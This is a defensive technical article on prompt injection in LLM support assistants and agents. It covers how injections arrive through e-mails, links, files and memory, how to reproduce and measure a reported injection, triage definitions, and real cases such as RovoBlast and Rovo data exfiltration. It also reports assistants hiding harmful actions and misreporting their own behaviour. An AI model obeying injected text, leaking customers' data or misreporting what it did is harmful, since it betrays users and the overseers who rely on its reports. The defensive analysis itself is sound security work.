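# Prompt injection in production LLM features: triage, direct and indirect injection, and hardening

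## What prompt injection is and why deployed features are exposed to it

Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction against the intent of the developer or user. The text can come from a stranger, and a product built on the model then acts for that stranger, for example by giving out a customer's address or sending a message the user didn't request. The OWASP foundation publishes widely used lists of software security risks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, cites the 2026 edition of OWASP's list for applications built on language models, which still ranks prompt injection first.

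The term "prompt injection" appeared in a tweet in May 2022, and Willison (2022) popularized it that September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. In those early cases, the attacker typed the injected text directly into the feature. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which a third party plants the text in content that the feature later retrieves for someone else.

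### How a feature assembles its input

Suppose an online shop has a support assistant that can look up orders and send replies. Customers chat with it on the shop's website, and staff use it to answer tickets that arrive by e-mail. The shop rents the model from a provider instead of training its own, and its engineers wrote the software that collects pieces of text, puts them in order and passes them to the model.

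Suppose a customer emails to ask where a parcel is, and a staff member opens the ticket and asks the assistant to deal with it. The software starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which here cover tone, refund policy and the use of each tool. It adds the staff member's request, the body of the email and a passage about delivery times that it finds by searching the shop's help pages. The model first outputs a tool call, a request that ordinary software carries out, in this case to fetch the order record. The software appends the record to the earlier text and runs the model again. The model then writes an answer and makes another tool call to send it. The website chat works the same way, except that the customer's typed message replaces the staff request and the email.

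| Part of the input | Who can write in it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's developers |
| User's message | The customer in the chat, or a member of staff in the ticket view |
| E-mail in a ticket | Anyone who knows the support address |
| Help pages | The shop's editors |
| Order record | The shop's systems, and the customer who typed a delivery note at checkout |

Untrusted content is any input that someone other than the developer or the current user can write or influence. The e-mail qualifies, and so does the order record, which is easier to miss because it comes from the shop's own database. When a member of staff looks up an order, the delivery note in it is a stranger's text. Strictly, even the help pages count, since an editor is neither the developer nor the user, and an intruder might get an editor's password.

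The shop's software may keep all these parts as separate, labelled messages, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words that each have a number. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a library of open models, explains the conversion. A template turns the messages into one string and inserts control tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, but the chat is "still just a sequence of tokens".

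*OpenAI Harmony Response Format* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a complete example of the input to a gpt-oss model. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco. When the model is ready to answer, its input contains, in order, a system message, the developer's instructions and list of available functions, the user's question, the model's own reasoning, its call to the weather function, the function's result and a marker that opens the model's next turn. The format has five roles, and when instructions conflict, the order of priority is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. What most developers call the system prompt goes in the developer message. There is no role for a retrieved document, so an e-mail or a help page has to go inside another kind of message, usually the user's or a tool's.

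That order of priority is a habit the model learns in training. Nothing in an ordinary model checks a passage's label before the passage can affect the next token. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured models' internal states and found that models represent text that sounds like a user's message as one, even when its label marks it as a tool result. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that doesn't create a hard security boundary.

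### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The name "prompt injection" recalls an older fault, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. SQL injection happens when a program builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, and the database executes part of that text as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank where the value belongs and passes the value separately. The database engine fixes the command's structure before it fills in the blank, so nothing in the value can change that structure.

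Willison drew this parallel in a 2022 post and hoped for the same fix, a model interface with one slot for instructions and others for data. In an April 2023 update, he wrote that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

People still compare prompt injection to SQL injection, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the comparison does harm. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, sets out the argument. In SQL, an instruction is something the database engine does, while data is something it stores or uses in a query. This distinction is built into the engine, and parameterised queries enforce it. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it predicts the next token from all the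 text so far.

David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, in which a candidate hides a line telling the model to approve their CV. No setting makes the model treat the CV only as data. Developers can mark it as data, train the model to favour the recruiter's instructions, or try to detect the hidden line, but each method adds a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) make the same point about grammar in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. A parser can tell SQL code from a value because SQL has a formal grammar, but natural language has no formal grammar that would separate instructions from data.

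How permanent is this? David C is careful, and writes only that prompt injection may well never be fully mitigated. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and offer a proof. Imagine a detector that sees one of the model's internal representations and must decide whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely beforehand, the lowest error any detector can reach is

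½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector is still wrong 5% of the time. At the model's entrance the overlap is certain, since a word such as "write" gets the same vector in the system prompt as in an e-mail.

The proof is less secure for the model's deeper layers, where context has reshaped the vectors. A model might in principle have learned to keep the two kinds of text apart there, but Pant and colleagues assume that it has not done so completely. Their other main argument is that training covers finitely many examples, while the same content can take infinitely many forms, so training cannot guarantee that the model will make the same decisions about tools for all of them. This seems right as a limit on what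 training can guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a real feature will fail.

The theorem does not apply to a model that processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, or to one whose internal connections physically bar untrusted text from the computations that matter. Nor does it apply where software outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead, and the shop can build that check now. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to change the model itself by rotating the vectors of data tokens, so that from the first layer onward the model has a signal of which tokens are data. The modified models separated instructions from data better, but a clearer signal makes confusing the two less likely without ruling it out.

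David C wants developers to think of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem rather than as code injection. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they lack themselves. In the shop, a stranger who sends an e-mail cannot open the order database, but the assistant can, and its lookup tool accepts any order number because staff answer questions about every order. An e-mail that steers the assistant gains that access. Developers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so they are left with making attacks less likely and less damaging. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

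The practical advice is to ask what an attacker could do if they could use the feature's tools directly. In the shop's case, they could read any order and send mail in the shop's name. The NCSC gave similar interim advice in August 2026 on agents, which are features where the model chooses and makes a series of tool calls. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC warned organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework, because attackers can bypass them.

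I would not throw the SQL comparison out altogether, and neither would Narisetty and colleagues.

They argue that SQL injection was fixed by changing the structure of the query, because recognising malicious queries never worked well enough. With a language model, that structure has to go around the model, at the point where a tool call takes effect. David C draws a different lesson from the same history. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when a great many websites already used databases, and it took a decade of breaches to bring in better defaults. Companies are now building language models into most of their applications, and the same thing could happen again.

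### Injection, jailbreak and vulnerability

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, which is a user's attempt to make a model produce content that its safety rules forbid. Willison (2024) objected to this in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. By Willison's definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself, while prompt injection attacks an application and is possible only if the application joins untrusted text to a prompt that the developer wrote.

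A customer who coaxes the shop's assistant into explaining how to make a weapon is using a jailbreak, and the harm would be much the same in any other chat window. It is an injection when an e-mailed ticket makes the assistant disclose another customer's order, which is possible only because the shop connected the model to its orders and mail. One message can be both, but the distinction helps settle who has to act, since the model's provider maintains the safety rules and the shop's engineers chose the tools.

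Not every injection is a security problem. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025) points out that any text in a model's input is there to influence the output, so influence alone is little evidence of a vulnerability. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability when it has a security impact, such as exfiltration (the transfer of private data to an attacker) or an action that the user did not intend. In its rules for rating reports, *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, the company likewise ties an injection's severity to its impact. It assesses harmful content separately, without severity ratings, and does not regard the extraction of a service's system prompt as a vulnerability.

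On this view, an e-mail that makes the assistant send out someone else's address exposes a vulnerability, while one that only makes it draft its answer in rhyme is a curiosity. This distinction is a sensible way to keep a security team's workload manageable. But both e-mails reach the assistant by the same route, and how useful that route is to an attacker depends on which tools the assistant has. If the shop lets the assistant issue refunds next month, the team will need to reassess the rhyming e-mail, because an attacker might use the same route to trigger a refund.

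### Probabilistic and deterministic defences

A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out. One example is a system prompt that tells the assistant to disregard instructions inside e-mails, since the model may still follow them. Microsoft uses system prompts of this kind and classes them as probabilistic.

Attackers are more likely to get past such defences when they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, in tests where attackers used adaptive indirect injections against coding agents. The attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate with a hundred attempts would have been about 99%, so some targets evidently resist no matter how often the attacker tries. Even so,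 an attacker can make many attempts against a feature that reads support e-mail, because anyone can keep sending messages to the address.

A deterministic defence is a rule, enforced by ordinary software, that blocks a given effect whatever the model outputs. In Microsoft's example, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could make an assistant's answer include an image from an attacker's server, with private data in the image's address. The user's browser would send the data to that server when it fetched the image. Microsoft blocked this path, so the data can no longer leave that way even if the model follows the injected text.

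Such a guarantee covers only what the rule restricts. Suppose the shop's software lets the assistant reply only to the address on the ticket. An injection then can't make it write to anybody else. But the attacker may well be the person who sent the ticket, in which case the rule would allow the assistant to send them another customer's details. To prevent that, the shop also needs a rule that limits lookups to the orders of the customer who sent the ticket.

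## Reproducing a reported injection

Suppose a customer complains that a stranger knows her home address. The shop's staff search the sent mail and find that the assistant gave her address in a reply to someone who had written about a parcel. Nobody on the staff had asked it to. This looks like an injection, but the assistant may have looked up the wrong order number. To find out, the engineers have to reproduce the leak in a copy of the system, trace it to a particular piece of text and measure how often that text causes it.

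The person who handled the ticket may not have noticed anything wrong. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a three-week competition in which an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user by giving an ordinary answer. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded.

The model's account of its own behaviour is also unreliable. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* tested whether consumer assistants obey hidden text on web pages. It relied on server logs because assistants had misreported their own behaviour in two earlier tests. If the engineers ask the shop's assistant why it sent the address, it will probably give a plausible reason, but they should put no weight on it.

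### Saving the evidence

Engineers should copy the records before they change anything. If someone rewrites the system prompt first, the team may no longer be able to test the version that failed.

| Record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Full input, in its original order | The surrounding text can affect whether the model follows an injection |
| Full output | Staff may have seen only the last part of it |
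| Retrieved documents | An editor may have changed the help page since |
| Tool calls and their results | The calls are the harmful actions, and a result may contain the injection |
| Model version | Another version may resist the same text |
| System prompt | It sets the rules that the assistant had at the time |
| Sampling settings | They control how much the output varies from run to run |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier conversations become part of the input |

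The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, publishes a similar list for businesses that use language models. It adds the user's identity, whether a person approved each tool call, where the output ended up and any recent change in permissions. It omits sampling settings and stored memory. For tool results, it includes only the status and the size of the returned data, which may be enough to spot an unusually large lookup but not to replay it. If a delivery note contained the injection, the shop needs the note itself to reproduce it.

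Reproducing a reported injection also requires the text as the model received it, which may differ from what a person sees. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page. One version contained an extra problem that was invisible to readers but could be extracted by software. Both assistants solved the extra problem, which would not appear in a screenshot submitted as evidence.

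Injected text may not appear in the server logs a team would naturally check. In an example from Microsoft, an attacker hides an instruction in the part of a web address that follows the # sign. Browsers don't send that part to the website, so the site's logs show a normal visit. But a summarising tool that copies the full address into its prompt passes the instruction to the model, and only a log of the model's input will contain it.

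HTTP headers, the technical information that a web server sends along with a page, are just as easy to overlook. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) describes a scan in which about half of the confirmed injections were in headers. The scan started from 3,963 known indicator phrases, so the share could be quite different for injections that are worded differently. The article also recommends ordering events by trace, a record of which step triggered which, instead of by time. The shop's assistant may be handling several tickets at once, and sorting by time alone would mix their events together.

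If the shop logged only the final reply, the engineers can rebuild some of the input from the ticket and the current order record. They can't recover a help page that an editor has overwritten without keeping the old version, or what was in the assistant's memory that day. They would have to guess at these, and they would learn little from a failed replay, because a wrong guess might have caused the failure.

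Complete logs also create a privacy risk, because they hold a second copy of customers' addresses, orders and complaints that an intruder or a curious employee could read. Where full prompts are too sensitive to store, the Isle of Man centre suggests redacting them or keeping a hash with the time, user and model. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. Engineers can use it to check whether an e-mail in the ticket system is exactly the one the assistant read, but they cannot turn it back into text and replay it. Redaction preserves more, unless the software blanks out the field containing the injection, which is likely if that field is a delivery note.

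A reasonable compromise for the shop is to keep full records for a few weeks, with access limited to a handful of people, and then reduce them to hashes and metadata. When a report comes in, someone marks the relevant records to be kept in full past that period. The right period depends on how late complaints tend to arrive, which the shop will learn only from experience.

### Replaying in an isolated copy

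The isolated copy runs the same software, model version and system prompt as the live assistant, but has no connection to real customers. The engineers fill it with dummy accounts, each with an address containing a unique made-up word. If that word turns up in an outgoing message, they know which record it came from. The copy's send tool writes messages to a file but reports them as sent, because an error message would add new text to the model's input and might make it do something it never did in the live system.

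A test on live services can go wrong even if all the data is fake. Irarrázaval invited the public to e-mail an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file (*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, 2026). More than 6,000 messages arrived, and Google suspended the assistant's mail account for three days because the traffic had set off its fraud detection.

The secret never leaked, but the runs affected one another. Irarrázaval at first gave the assistant its e-mails in batches, and when a batch opened with obvious injections, the assistant became more suspicious of the e-mails that followed. Around the 500th message, it wrote in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise. Irarrázaval then gave each e-mail a fresh context. The shop's engineers should do the same, and restore the saved memory before every run.

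If the suspect text arrived late in a long series of tool calls, the engineers can start the replay there instead of at the beginning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which Gray Swan collected 85 recorded agent runs and had the model continue each one from the point where the injected text entered, with everything before it unchanged. The report warns that a recorded run can produce unexpected behaviour when a different model continues it, which is a good reason for the shop to replay on the version that failed.

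*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark study of indirect injection, is a good example of how to document such runs. It lists each model's exact identifier, the temperature, the system message and the conditions that end a run (a reply without a tool call or a limit of 500 messages). The identifier for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a date, while the one for GLM-5 is only a name. A provider could later put a changed model behind an undated name, so the shop should use dated identifiers where it can.

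The study ran every model at temperature 0. Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely one. That suits a benchmark, where researchers want stable results. But if the shop's live assistant runs at a higher temperature, replaying at 0 could make an injection that works three times in ten seem to work every time or never.

Before the first run, the team also has to decide what counts as success. In the research that *AutoPI* (2026) reviews, a program usually checks for success by reading the state of the test environment or the model's tool calls. Searching the output for a marker word is easier but can mislead. Eric (2026), in *第二週回顧* (a "second-week review" from a series on application security), tested ten kinds of injection five times each on a summarising tool. In one run, the answer contained the success marker because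 the model quoted it in a refusal. For the shop, a run should count as a success only if the assistant calls the send tool with another customer's marked address in the message.

### Why one run proves little

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. The security company Pangea collected nearly 330,000 injection attempts in a public challenge in March 2025. BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that an attempt that failed could later succeed with identical content.

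Suppose the injection in the shop's case works 30% of the time. A single replay will fail 70% of the time, and an engineer who stops after that failure will close a genuine report. The chance that every replay fails drops to about 17% with five replays and about 3% with ten. A single success is more informative than a single failure because it shows that the injection can work, but it is very weak evidence of how often.

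So the engineers run the replay 20 times and count 6 successes. Their estimate of the attack success rate, the share of repeated runs in which the injection achieves its effect, is 6/20, or 30%. To see how far chance might have pushed that number, they can compute a Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.3), n is the number of runs (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives (0.396 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or about 15% to 52%. If the team used this method on many different injections, roughly 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for their injection.

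That range is wide, and the team should report it alongside the 30%. The textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar interval here, 10% to 50%. But when no run succeeds, it gives an interval of zero width, which would wrongly imply that 20 failures prove the attack impossible. The Wilson interval for 0 successes in 20 runs goes up to about 16%.

More runs narrow the interval, and they needn't be expensive. Irarrázaval spent a little over $500 on more than 6,000 e-mails, or roughly eight cents each. At that price, 20 replays cost less than two dollars and 300 about $25, although a longer task would cost more. (How many runs a team needs after a repair is a separate calculation, which belongs with regression tests.)

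### Finding the source by removal

The engineers now know that the leak is real, but a stranger could have written several parts of the input. They can find the responsible part by removing one at a time and repeating the runs. When they remove the e-mail, they should replace it with a plain question about a parcel, because otherwise nothing would prompt the assistant to look up an order.

Suppose they get these results:

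| Input | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6 of 20 |
| Without the help-page passage | 7 of 20 |
| Without the delivery note | 5 of 20 |
| With a plain question instead of the e-mail | 0 of 20 |

The small differences between the first three rows are well within chance, but the last row is hard to explain that way. If the e-mail made no difference and the true rate were 30%, the probability of 20 failures in a row would be less than 0.1%. Even at a true rate of 15%, the low end of the interval, it would be only about 4%. With five runs per row, the same pattern would have been very weak evidence.

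Removal can also miss the source. If the assistant had copied the injected text from the e-mail into its memory, either copy might cause the leak on its own, and removing only one would change nothing. The engineers should therefore also start from a clean input and add one suspect part at a time. In this example, the leak should return when they add the original e-mail.

Howard's two quizzes were a removal test of this kind, since the documents differed only in the hidden text. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, similarly went from a real incident to a controlled test. Its *Threat report* (2026) describes how the company's researchers found programs on its network that contained injected text meant to sway its AI-based detection. They then put varying amounts of such text into programs they already knew were malicious. Because they knew the right verdict, they could attribute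 a wrong one to the added text with more confidence.

The position of the injected text may matter too. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested this in 20 scenarios by varying which tool result in a series carried the injection. For the shop, this means keeping the rest of the input in place when it removes a part, so that the removal test doesn't also become a test of position. The study's 20 scenarios show how many situations an injection works in, whereas the shop's 20 runs are meant to show how often it works in one.

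### Rare failures and OpenAI's 50% rule

An injection that rarely works can still be a threat if the assistant reads it often. Suppose an attacker's text works 1% of the time and the assistant reads it 500 times. The chance that it never works is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one success is about 99.3%. On average, it will work five times.

An e-mail to the support desk may enter the model's input only once or twice, but a sentence that an intruder adds to a popular help page enters it every time the search finds that page, which could happen 500 times in less than a day. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, notes that in indirect injection in general, an attacker has to plant the text in a shared document or web page only once, and later runs, possibly by several different agents, keep triggering it.

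The 99.3% figure assumes that the exposures are independent. Imagine a hundred different injected texts, one of which always works while the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but if one text is picked at random and the assistant reads it 500 times, the chance of any success is still only 1%. Real cases fall somewhere in between. In the Opus 4.5 tests, which Gray Swan ran according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate after ten tries was close to what independent attempts would give, but after a hundred it was far below what they would give. The simple formula is more reliable when the success rate was measured on one text in one configuration, as the shop's was, than when it is an average over many.

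This arithmetic is relevant to a rule in the public safety bounty programme that OpenAI (2026) announced on 25 March. Researchers can report third-party injections that make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak the user's data, but the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time".

The rule makes sense for triage. If an injection works half the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works 1% of the time, the reviewer would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance, and would have about an 80% chance of seeing nothing in the first 20. A company that receives many reports can't run 300 tests on each, especially if most turn out to be wrong.

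The rule works much less well as a measure of danger. The shop's injection, at an estimated 30%, would miss the threshold, yet over ten exposures it would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The 1% injection has only a fiftieth of the required success rate, but it will still almost certainly succeed at least once if it sits on a busy page. OpenAI's rule only decides which outside reports qualify for the programme, and the company may well investigate rarer failures on its own. Another company would be making a mistake if it used the threshold to decide what to repair.

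The cut-off is also less sharp than it looks, because OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement how many runs a researcher has to make. With a true rate of 30%, ten runs will produce five or more successes about 15% of the time. Conversely, 6 successes in 20 don't quite rule out a true rate of 50%, since the interval reaches 52%. The shop could reasonably use a threshold like OpenAI's to decide which reports its engineers look at first. Before deciding whether to close any of the others, it should estimate how many times the assistant will read the text.

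### Measurements across many models

A published study might seem to let the shop look up how vulnerable its model is instead of doing the work itself. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), published on the trade site eSecurity Planet on 15 October 2026, presents what its subtitle calls an adaptive, isolated-variable method from a study of 14 models. Adaptive testing, in which the attacker changes the attack in response to what the target does, is sound in principle. So is isolating a variable, which means changing one thing at a time, as in the shop's removal test.

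But Salbego has a stake in the subject. eSecurity Planet's profile, *J.D. Salbego* (2026), identifies Salbego as the founder and chief executive of ClawSecure, which sells security software for AI agents, and as the leader of its red team, which attacks systems to test them. Such a company gains customers when agents look vulnerable. The results could still be right, but a buyer should want an outside group to reproduce them before relying on a ranking of the 14 models.

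*INFUSE* (2026), an academic benchmark from the same month, covers more models. It paired 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and recorded 41,824 attack runs on 19 models. A substantial fraction of the attacks compromised the agent, and more capable models were not automatically more robust. Explicit refusals were rare. A model that ignores an injection usually just continues its task, so a team scoring a replay would overestimate the attack success rate if it counted only refusals as resistance.

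Those totals work out to about 2,200 runs per model, and 40 tasks with 56 scenarios make 2,240 possible pairs, so each model was probably tested on most pairs about once. That gives a good estimate of a model's average over many situations, but little information about any single one, such as the shop's.

The shop also cannot directly compare rates from different studies. VentureBeat reports that each AI lab measures prompt injection in its own way and that the results are not comparable. Many published rates also come from a fixed set of injected texts, and *AutoPI* notes that adaptive tests have repeatedly overturned such figures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, concluded from its experiments on agent hijacking that evaluations need to be adaptive.

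The shop's own 30% has the same weakness because it comes from one e-mail, and a sender who rewrote the text a few times might do better. The team should treat it as evidence that injection by e-mail can work, and as a low estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

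## Telling direct from indirect injection

The removal test traced the leaked address to an e-mail written by a stranger. This is an indirect injection, because a member of staff was using the assistant when the text entered the model's input. If the stranger had typed the same text into the website chat, it would have been a direct injection, because the writer would also have been the user.

Many reports are this easy to classify. One harder case is when a user clicks a link that fills the chat box with somebody else's text. Whether that counts as direct or indirect injection depends on the definition the team has adopted, and published definitions differ.

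### Where the published definitions disagree

Microsoft calls direct injection "user prompt injection" (UPIA) and indirect injection "cross-prompt injection" (XPIA). OWASP's *LLM01*, the prompt injection entry in its list of risks, has used the words "direct" and "indirect" since an early edition. MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has *Direct* and *Indirect* among the sub-entries of *LLM Prompt Injection* (AML.T0051). NIST defines both classes in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* summarises.

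| Source | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A user's input tries to get round safety systems for a dangerous goal | A well-intentioned user has the system process content from a malicious third party |
| OWASP, early edition | A malicious user overwrites or reveals the system prompt | The model accepts input from an outside source that an attacker can control |
| MITRE | An adversary injects text as a user of the model | The text enters through a separate data channel, such as a website or database |
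| NIST, as IBM summarises it | A user enters a prompt that causes unintended or unauthorised actions | An attacker poisons or degrades the data that the model draws on |

Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking counts as direct injection. The early OWASP entry treated the two as the same thing, although SC Media reports that the foundation had moved to a broader view by 2025. MITRE still gives harmful content as an example of what a direct attacker may want. Willison objected that the edition of NIST's taxonomy current in January 2024 wrongly classified jailbreaking as direct injection. A company that counts direct injections by one of these definitions will include customers who only wanted the assistant to say something offensive.

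The definitions also differ on whether injection requires malice. Microsoft's direct class requires a user who is trying to bypass a safety system, and its indirect class requires a malicious third party. OWASP's 2025 wording allows for direct injections the user didn't intend. NIST defines the direct class by the resulting action, regardless of the user's intent.

A team can classify an injection by who wrote it or by the channel it came through. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre uses the channel, so an injection is direct if the attacker types it into the input field and indirect if it sits in content that the model reads. Asking whether the user wrote it usually gives the same answer. The answers differ if a customer puts an injection in the delivery note of their own order and then asks about that order in the chat. The injection is direct by writer, because the customer is the user,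 but indirect by channel, because the text arrives through the order record. A team needs to know both, because the writer matters more for deciding whom to trust and the channel for deciding what to repair.

MITRE also defines a *Triggered* class for injections set off by a user's action or an event in the victim's environment, possibly long after the attacker planted the text. This class describes when an injection takes effect, so it overlaps with the others. The e-mail to the shop was indirect, and it was also triggered because it did nothing until someone opened the ticket.

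OWASP (2026) published its current edition on 3 August. According to the software company Respan, the entry on prompt injection now covers input that does not come from a user or that people cannot read. The input can arrive in retrieved content, a tool's output, an image, an audio track or the model's stored memory. This is a good checklist of channels, but it does not identify who the attacker was or whose access they gained.

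### Four questions for triage

A team can avoid most of these arguments by recording the facts behind the label. Four questions cover those facts, and the table lists the answers for each of the two injection routes into the shop's assistant.

| Question | A customer types in the chat | A stranger's e-mail arrives as a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text? | The person using the assistant | Someone who is not using it |
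| By which channel did it enter? | The user's message | The body of the e-mail, alongside the staff member's request |
| Whose permissions did the assistant use? | The shop's, which cover every order | The staff member's, which also cover every order |
| Whom did it harm? | Another customer | Another customer |

The last row may be surprising for the chat, because people who inject text into their own conversation with a plain chatbot can, for the most part, harm only themselves. Microsoft made this point about Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak that its researchers discovered. Crescendo got past content filters but did not directly threaten other users' privacy or the security of the system.

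The shop's assistant is different because it has tools. A customer logged in to the website can see only their own orders, but the assistant's lookup tool accepts any order number, so a customer who steers the assistant can get a stranger's address. The design is risky even without an attacker, since a mistyped order number could expose the wrong record.

A proof of concept that Willison described in 2025 closely resembles the e-mailed ticket. Cato CTRL, a threat research team, targeted Atlassian's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. An outsider files a support ticket containing an injection. When an employee later invokes an AI action on the ticket, the injection runs with the employee's privileges and either copies internal data into the outsider's ticket or alters internal records.

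The employee in that attack and the staff member at the shop may both lose nothing personally. MITRE says an indirect injection may aim to gain a foothold in the system or to target an unwitting user, but the customer whose address leaked was not using the assistant. If the triage form has only one box for "affected user", someone will probably enter the staff member's name and overlook the customer.

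The answers can change when the feature does. Suppose the shop lets the assistant answer simple tickets at night, with no staff involved. The same e-mail could now arguably count as direct injection, since its sender is the only person who could be called a user. The label isn't worth debating, because a stranger still wrote the text and the lookup tool can still open every order. The practical difference is that no employee is there to notice an odd reply.

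Separate answers also make an incident easier to find later. For its 2026 edition, OWASP compared a vote among practitioners with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have fallen outside the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the difference to strong defences. Labelling may also have contributed, because a database could just as well file a leak like the shop's under disclosure of sensitive information, which is second on the list.

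### Text that the user sent but did not write

Suppose a customer sends the shop a long complaint on social media, and an employee pastes it into the assistant without reading to the end. Any injection in the complaint enters as part of the user's own message, so it is direct if classified by channel but indirect if classified by author. Microsoft avoids the choice by listing pasted prompts as a separate route, under social engineering.

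The shop's software receives the employee's own words and the pasted customer text as one message from a trusted employee, and has no way to separate them. A separate box for pasted customer text would let the software treat that text as untrusted, if staff remember to use it.

A link can enter an attacker's prompt without the victim pasting it. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a flaw in Rovo, the AI assistant from Atlassian, which makes the work tracker Jira and the document store Confluence. Rovo accepted a prompt from a web address, so when a logged-in employee clicked an attacker's link, the attacker's text ran as if the employee had entered it. Rovo gave no warning, did not ask for confirmation and did not label the text as coming from outside. It could search whatever the employee could open, and one of its built-in tools could browse the web, which gave the attacker a way to extract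 the data. Atlassian has fixed the flaw, which Varonis made public in August 2026.

The attack didn't need to bypass permissions, because the employee was entitled to read the documents. It was also hard to recognise afterwards, because it left an audit trail resembling ordinary research (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*). An investigator who had only the model's input would see a harmful request in the employee's message and might well blame the employee. A removal test wouldn't correct the mistake, since it identifies the text that caused the leak but not who wrote it. To trace the text's origin, the investigator needs logs that record how it got into the chat box, and in particular whether a link put it there.

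In the same month, the security company PromptArmor reported another attack on the same assistant in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*. The victim uploads a file that contains hidden text and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo then opens an address on the attacker's website and sends the contents of tickets and documents with the request. PromptArmor calls this a zero-click attack, and the term fits because uploading a file is normal use.

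This is a plain indirect injection, since a third party wrote the text and it entered in a document. Turning off web search for a whole organisation did not prevent the attack, because that setting left the tool that opens pages enabled. PromptArmor told Atlassian about the problem on 23 May and, when it published its findings more than two months later, reported that Rovo was still vulnerable. Both PromptArmor and Varonis sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in such findings. Atlassian's repair is good evidence that Varonis was right about the link. The public evidence for the file attack is PromptArmor's own demonstration, which includes server logs containing the stolen tickets.

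The two Rovo attacks involve the same permissions and harm but use different channels. If Rovo had asked for confirmation before running a prompt from a link, the employee would have had a chance to stop RovoBlast, but the attack through the uploaded file would still have worked. Limiting the addresses that Rovo may contact could have blocked both attacks, as long as the limit covered the research tool as well as the tool that opens pages.

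### Instructions that wait in memory

Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations. Microsoft found companies trying to add their own notes through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Each button opened the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in e-mail traffic over 60 days and identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor, across 14 industries. Free tools were available to generate the links. These figures count attempts and don't show how many people clicked or how often an assistant stored the note. Microsoft writes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

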